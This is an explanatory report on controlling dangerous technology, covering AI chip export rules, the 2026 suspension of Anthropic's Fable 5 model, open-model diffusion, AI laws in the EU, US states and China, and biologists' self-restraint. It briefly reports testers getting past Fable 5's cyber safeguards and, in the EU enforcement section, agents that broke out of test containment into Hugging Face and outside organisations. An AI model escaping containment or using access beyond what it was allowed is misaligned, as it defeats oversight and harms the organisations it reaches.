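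National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide the information as a warning sign. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese firms. This makes a breach easier to find than before, because somebody has to ask who is using the computers. But a customer can use another company to conceal its identity, and the government will depend on foreign data centres to find out who their customers are.

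The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the export office had advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules, since nothing is shipped to the customer. The office had supported a bill to give it this authority, but Congress had not passed it. The rule was due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November, so it is too early to say how well it works. It exempts systems used only to recommend products or content.

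Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had helped persuade Trump to allow chip sales to China. He resigned four days before the rule appeared, after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) notes that nobody has accused Huang or Nvidia of making illegal sales. His departure removed the industry's most influential opponent of stricter controls, at least for a time.

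### Have the chip controls worked?

The controls have probably done most to limit the number of advanced chips China can make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is stuck with an older manufacturing process because it can't buy the best machines. Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, has tried to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its assumptions about Huawei's output are very generous, and it still projects that Huawei's chips would provide 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives a less stark comparison for 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip and Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, mostly weakened versions.

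People in the industry also say the shortage is real. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his firm's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. High black-market prices also suggest a shortage, though Beijing's own import limits now help keep them high.

The chip shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. It may have slowed them, but nobody can observe what they would have built with unlimited chips. The shortage also gave them reasons to use chips more efficiently and to buy from Huawei. A Chinese company that switches to domestic chips is unlikely to switch back, even if the United States lifts the controls, so the controls may preserve an American lead for now but weaken American influence in the long run. Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on how much the next few years matter.

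### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government applied export law to an AI model itself. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. On 12 June the government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for everyone to comply. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

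The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a way past its safeguards to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but without published evidence outsiders can't judge who was right.

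The order did not last long. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that the government had let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help the government develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

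PGP could no longer be recalled within days of its release. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw a model within hours of receiving a letter, even though hundreds of millions of people could use it, because the model ran on servers the company controlled and users never held a copy. This gives governments much stronger control than they had over encryption. But the control is crude, since a rule aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans, and it depends on the developer keeping the model's parameters to itself.

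### How fast AI spreads anyway

Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it, and no order can retrieve the copies. How well a limit on spread works therefore depends mainly on how long it takes an open model to match the best closed models.

Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests of ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier edition of the comparison, the gap was three months. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's Kimi series, so chip controls have not kept China from contributing to the spread of such models.

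The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag would then be seven or eight months rather than four. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's products so profitable.

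The cost of using AI has fallen even faster. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the price of running a model as good as the original ChatGPT's fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). A small business or a criminal who can't afford a capability at first may be able to soon afterwards.

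Developers also need less computing power over time to train a model of a given ability, because they find better methods and data. Researchers who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 estimated that the amount needed halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold fall each year. In Epoch's table, GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train and scores 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth as many and scores 146. These figures are estimates, and not all of the improvement comes from better algorithms, because later developers can also learn from the leader's published work and its model's answers.

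If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, a reduction by a factor *R* takes

years = log *R* ÷ log *r*

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time to a tenfold reduction | Time to a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |

The 3-fold rate is close to the historical estimate. Some newer estimates are considerably higher, but they do not all measure the same thing.

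This has practical consequences for any rule based on an amount of computing, including the thresholds in treaties and statutes. Take the 750 H100s that a Chinese company can rent in one data centre without triggering the November rule. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need almost 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. After a tenfold improvement in methods, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 39 days. At the 3-fold rate that would happen in just over two years, and at the 16-fold rate before the end of 2027. (A real developer would also need chips for experiments, so both times are too short.)

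Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that more efficient methods give more people access to a given ability, but also help those with the most computing power reach new abilities first. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead for many years, even though they can't keep any particular ability scarce for long. This is more useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of China than to one that fears a specific danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, because a weapon is just as dangerous when someone else has a better model.

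### Resilience or delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, conclude from this kind of evidence that limiting spread is the wrong goal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue for resilience instead, which means preparing societies so that misuse does less damage and they recover faster. They expect attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few holders to fail as training gets cheaper, unless governments adopt very intrusive surveillance. They argue that such attempts would also do harm. If only a few companies can offer advanced AI, those companies gain a great deal of power, a flaw in one widely used model affects everybody who depends on it, and independent researchers and defenders lose access to the tools they need.

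They prefer to put defences where attacks do their damage. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email service can examine the sender and the links. Software companies can use AI to find flaws in their own products before attackers do. These defences work against any model, wherever it was trained, and require no treaty. They limit harm, which is one of the three goals of containment.

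The encryption dispute supports Narayanan and Kapoor fairly well. Governments never got the power to read everything, and police turned to other methods of investigation, while strong encryption made banking and shopping online safer. But encryption was mainly a defensive technology. Its spread made most people harder to attack, and nobody can safely assume the same of every ability an AI model might have. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on their expectation that AI will change society over decades, which leaves time to adapt. People who expect very rapid progress have more reason to want barriers, even imperfect ones.

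The best argument for delay is that defenders can use the time. When the government began to ease the June restrictions, it restored Mythos 5 to cyber defenders first, which gave them a chance to find weaknesses before many attackers had an equivalent tool. Suppose defenders need six months to repair the software that a new model can break into, but an open model with the same ability appears after four. Attackers then have two months to exploit the unrepaired software, and delaying the open model by two months would prevent this. But if the vulnerable machines are old hospital equipment that will take three years to replace, a two-month delay makes very little difference, and spending money to replace the equipment sooner would do more good.

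## Laws that bind AI developers

National laws avoid the hardest part of a treaty, because a government can pass them without its rivals' consent and enforce them in its own courts. The European Union (EU), several American states and China all have laws that bind the companies behind general AI models. Most of these laws let a company train as powerful a model as it likes, but require it to look for dangers, describe its precautions and report what goes wrong.

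### How the EU AI Act reaches a model

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has been phasing it in since. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A separate part covers general-purpose models and applies to any developer that offers one in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

A developer's duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of such a model must keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

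The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model under an open licence.

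The threshold is already a poor guide to a model's ability. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above it and the much more capable DeepSeek-V3.2 is below it. The Commission could designate a model below the threshold, but it would first have to recognise the danger.

The Act describes these duties only in general terms, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. A company that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework for judging risks, including how much risk it will accept, and sends the Commission a report on each model before release. It must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only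 the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and can expect more questions about how they comply.

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Commission's AI Office now holds. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can examine the model itself, including the source code, with the help of outside experts. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

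### Many questions and no fines

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The office asked how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release.

The AI Office was most interested in two sets of incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI agents meant to be confined to a test had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays an unverified report that both companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the office sent the two companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic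 sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

Late in November, the European Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that the AI Office had asked about every instance in which a model broke out of containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the company had changed as a result. By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no restriction on any model. Some press reports called the inquiry an investigation, but in November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step.

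Whether the Act covers these incidents is also unclear. It exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that companies will contest this reading in court. The reading would let the Commission punish an escape but would do little to help regulators prevent one, because the Act would apply only after containment had failed.

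The AI Office is small for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on compliance and 38 on AI safety. The European Commission had asked for 38 more. The office also prefers persuasion, and the Commission calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice". The Commission's record with an older law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that fines will take years. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings against online platforms since 2023, but fines for only three companies, of between €120 million and €550 million. Some platforms changed their practices to end a case, so the lack of a fine does not always mean that enforcement failed.

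The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that influence hiring or lending, until 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

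### The American states

Most of the leading developers are in California, so its laws are unusually important. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. A year later he signed the milder SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which gives California some information about models before release. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

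New York weakened its RAISE Act before enacting it. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's law.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
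|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or designated by the Commission | Test models, reduce risks, secure models, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
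| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Neither American law in the table requires an independent check that a company follows its framework. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this by requiring annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California's 2026 laws cover auditors of AI systems (AB 1405) and independent organisations that verify those systems (SB 813). The California laws could matter a good deal if they create a competent auditing profession, because a legal duty to hire an auditor achieves little when few people know how to audit a frontier model.

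### Washington against the states

Congress has passed no comparable law, and much of the federal effort has gone into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrict those laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws.

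An order or statement of this kind cannot repeal a state law, but it can still have an effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

The leading federal bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A draft they released in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It would require audits and incident reports. According to Crowell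 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No state law in the table grants this power. The federal government has already used export law to take one model offline.

The Democrats' victory in the November elections changed the negotiations. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. It would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Congress may act first on chips. After Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned, leaders of both parties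 supported adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill.

Other members of Congress want to go much further. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill requiring companies to keep a working "kill switch". Trump can veto any of these bills, so the states may well keep writing most of America's AI law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill there on safety protocols and incident reports. He objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

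### China checks what AI tells the public

China has no single AI law and regulates general AI models mainly through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the state. It also prohibits discrimination and requires respect for privacy and intellectual property. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

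Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, developers keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

This gives Chinese officials more power over release than European or American regulators have, but they use it mainly to control information. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company can train a very powerful model for its own research without passing the assessment. A national safety framework published in 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

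### What the laws leave alone

All these laws aim mainly to limit harm. The European and American ones also try to reduce secrecy by making companies tell regulators, and sometimes the public, what they would otherwise keep to themselves. A few years ago, a developer could still conceal a dangerous accident without breaking any law specific to AI. None of the laws in force sets a maximum size for a training run. The closest they come to regulating development is requiring developers to give notice of large models in Europe and to report on internal use in California.

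These laws do little to limit the spread of AI models. The EU's security duty makes models harder to steal, but developers who meet the other requirements may still publish their models' weights. The Commission's power to recall a model is of little use once the developer has done so.

### Do companies follow European rules elsewhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence over companies outside its borders. Europe is a large market, and following its strict rules everywhere is often cheaper than making two versions of a product. Apple, for example, switched iPhones to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it in Europe.

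AI partly fits this pattern. Training a model is so expensive that few companies would train a separate one for Europe, so safety tests done to comply with EU rules should benefit users everywhere. The leading American developers signed the EU's code despite the US government's hostility to European regulation. But many of them had written safety frameworks before the Act applied to them, so their signatures don't show how much the Act changed what they do.

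Withholding a finished model from one region is much easier than training a second one. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 after the privacy regulator objected, then restored it with new privacy notices and age checks. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The known withdrawals mostly involve delays or single products.

Companies rarely leave the EU market altogether, and a simple calculation suggests why. If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, the largest fine, 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, would equal 15 per cent of its European revenue for one year. Leaving would cost it all of that revenue every year, so it makes sense only if compliance would use up the profit from the European business. Moving its headquarters would not exempt the company, because the law applies to whoever sells in the EU.

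The more serious limit on the Brussels effect is that it depends on sales. A company could keep its most powerful model for internal research, or sell it only to an army, since the Act exempts military uses. The US government can also make European regulators more cautious. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026, under another law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

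### Too weak, too costly or too kind to large companies

Safety campaigners think the laws are too weak, and they have good evidence. Companies decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Commission had to learn of some incidents from newspapers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face California's main duties. However, regulators and employees can hold a company to its published framework, and a company that publishes a misleading one now takes a legal risk. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so the absence of fines is little evidence yet of whether it will use them.

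Industry groups complain about the cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group assumes would come from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends mostly on assumed growth and is weak evidence of what the laws cost companies.

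The count of bills also covers every kind of AI law, while the rules for frontier developers are few and similar. The complaint is stronger for ordinary businesses. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, points to state laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do it. In Europe, dozens of chief executives asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, and the Omnibus has since granted much of that delay for high-risk systems. Virkkunen sees the opposite problem among frontier developers, saying in newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that competition is so fierce that companies do not seem to spend enough time and resources testing their models.

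The third complaint is that regulation protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, from smaller rivals. Europe's 2018 privacy law provides some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law took effect, and that the remaining business became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. The frontier AI laws are less likely to have this effect because they mostly exempt small companies. But this exemption is also a weakness, because a company with $400 million in revenue escapes the main duties in California and New York however capable its model is, and falling training costs will let more companies of that size build dangerous models.

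## Genetic engineering: scientists who restrained themselves

Scientists can sometimes restrain a technology without waiting for new laws. Biologists have tried to do this three times, with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, human embryo editing in the 2010s, and most recently mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has yet made.

### A seven-month pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object, and Berg eventually dropped that part of the work. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the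 academy asked Berg to take this on.

Berg gathered a small group, which published a letter in July 1974. The group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics and those that used DNA from animal viruses. It also asked them to think carefully before adding other animal DNA to bacteria. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to set up a committee to assess the risks and write rules, and it called for an international meeting of the scientists involved early in 1975. The letter had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have broken the pause.

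About 150 people attended the meeting that February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes it as quarrelsome. Specialists suspected that outsiders would restrict their field and spare others. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists they could face lawsuits, and that even the secretary of labour might write their rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later that year, thinks this made them more determined to agree. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it. The day after the meeting, the new NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

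The agreement replaced the pause with graded precautions. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched the strictness of precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. The NIH guidelines of 1976 defined four levels of laboratory, from P1, an ordinary room with good hygiene, to P4, a sealed room with airlocks. For some work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines still prohibited a few experiments.

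Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium E. coli was very unlikely to become dangerous. The NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978 and over the next few years exempted most experiments from them. It could do so partly because the rules, unlike a complete ban, had allowed low-risk work to continue, and that work produced much of the evidence for relaxing them.

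### Why laboratories complied

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do these experiments, and their leaders knew one another. A breach would have been hard to hide for long, because scientists earn credit by publishing. The pause was short and had a planned end. Nobody was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA. Genentech, the first company to specialise in it, opened in 1976, and its first drug, human insulin, reached the market in 1982.

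The NIH could also make what had been a promise among colleagues a condition of funding. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval. But the rules did not bind companies that took no federal money, although most said they would follow them.

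Competition was already putting strain on the rules. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and started again. If the commercial race had begun three years earlier, the 1974 letter might have had a much worse reception.

The scientists also had a selfish motive. *Trust in Science*, an article on the later debate about embryos, quotes Berg as saying they feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on their field. By that measure they succeeded. Congress considered several bills but passed none, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted riskier experiments at Harvard.

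### What was not on the agenda

Berg had the final say on the guest list, and the organisers decided what the guests would discuss. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of biological weapons, even though he thought recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology for making them. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left this out because some participants saw it as a question about the freedom of research. The final statement said only that some experiments were too dangerous to do with the precautions then available.

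The omission probably made little practical difference. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month later, and the Soviet Union was already using recombinant DNA in its secret weapons programme. Weapons scientists who could not publish had no reputation among foreign colleagues to lose and did not depend on the NIH.

The scientists also avoided discussing the social effects of their work. Science for the People, a group of politically active researchers, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the public should take part. According to Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, most people read it and threw it away. Nobody from the group attended, and one member later said that inviting a single left-wing critic to a conference of 150 people would have been "a set-up".

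*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the American debate moved in these years from whether people should alter human nature to how laboratories should prevent leaks. Biologists could answer the narrower question in four days, which helps explain why they agreed. The shift also left the harder question of altering human nature open when a technique for editing human embryos arrived.

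### Embryos that doctors may not implant

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made such editing practical in the 2010s. Doctors already use it to treat patients, whose children do not inherit the changes, but changes to an embryo can pass to every later generation. Some countries, including Germany and Canada, had outlawed such changes years earlier, but others had not. In March 2015 Berg, Baltimore and 16 others asked scientists not to attempt such changes in patients for the time being. In December a summit organised by the American, British and Chinese academies said it would be "irresponsible" to proceed until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The statement set no penalty and did not specify who would decide when these conditions had been met.

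In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court found that he had forged ethical approval and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Several American researchers had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm. Outsiders learned of the breach because He expected to be admired for it, and a clinic that only wanted customers could have kept a similar breach secret.

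More governments then added penalties that scientists could not impose. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Japan already prohibited the practice, and in July 2026 it passed a law setting its first penalties, which apply from July 2027. According to UA.News (2026), citing News-Medical, the law still allows basic research under government supervision. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed them.

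South Africa nearly became an exception when its 2024 research guidelines included a section on heritable editing that some experts read as permission. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), the country's research ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected, and a national consultation began in October 2026.

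The 2015 norm failed to prevent the first births. But no further births have come to light in the eight years since, a respectable record for a technique that many laboratories could attempt. Fear of prison must explain part of it. Demand was also low, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening several embryos and implanting an unaffected one. Editing would mainly help the few for whom screening fails. As with CFCs, having a substitute made restraint easier.

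### Private money arrives

That may be changing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as three American companies that in 2025 were considering editing embryos for pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu* cites reports that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates for early research because its rules are looser. Preventive says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its safety results, good or bad.

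Origin, too, is still doing laboratory research. Tie told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that if the technology proves safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it, and she hopes to persuade Congress to lift its ban. Not all the critics in the report object to the goal. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist, fears that a company that rushes will make a mistake and set the field back. The lawyer R. Alta Charo worries about clinics that open abroad to serve foreign patients. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks the companies really want to improve babies rather than cure disease.

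The NIH has little influence over this work. Since 1996 Congress has forbidden it to fund research that destroys human embryos, so American embryo research relies on other money. A funder that refuses to pay for a field gives up the chance to set conditions for it. The companies still have a reason to respect the norm, since they need regulators and patients to trust them, but their investors will eventually want something to sell. No credible international oversight exists. In October 2026 two American bioethicists argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for scientific standards backed by such oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

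### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and living things generally use only one. A mirror organism would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They thought scientists were at least a decade away from being able to make one. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but changed their minds because of their own analysis. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

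They recommended that nobody make such an organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make longer-lasting drugs. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. Kz24.news (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026, and that in July the think tank RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. Scientists and regulators discussed the subject in Singapore in September. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* shows that the European Commission's ethics advisers are also following the subject.

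None of these statements is binding. In the autumn of 2026, *The Economist* was still urging governments to agree not to fund mirror organisms, so evidently they had not yet agreed. The danger is also uncertain. British government advisers noted that the reversed structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system could also make it less able to infect people. But nobody can settle the question by making a mirror bacterium and watching what happens, which is how biologists resolved many of their doubts about recombinant DNA.

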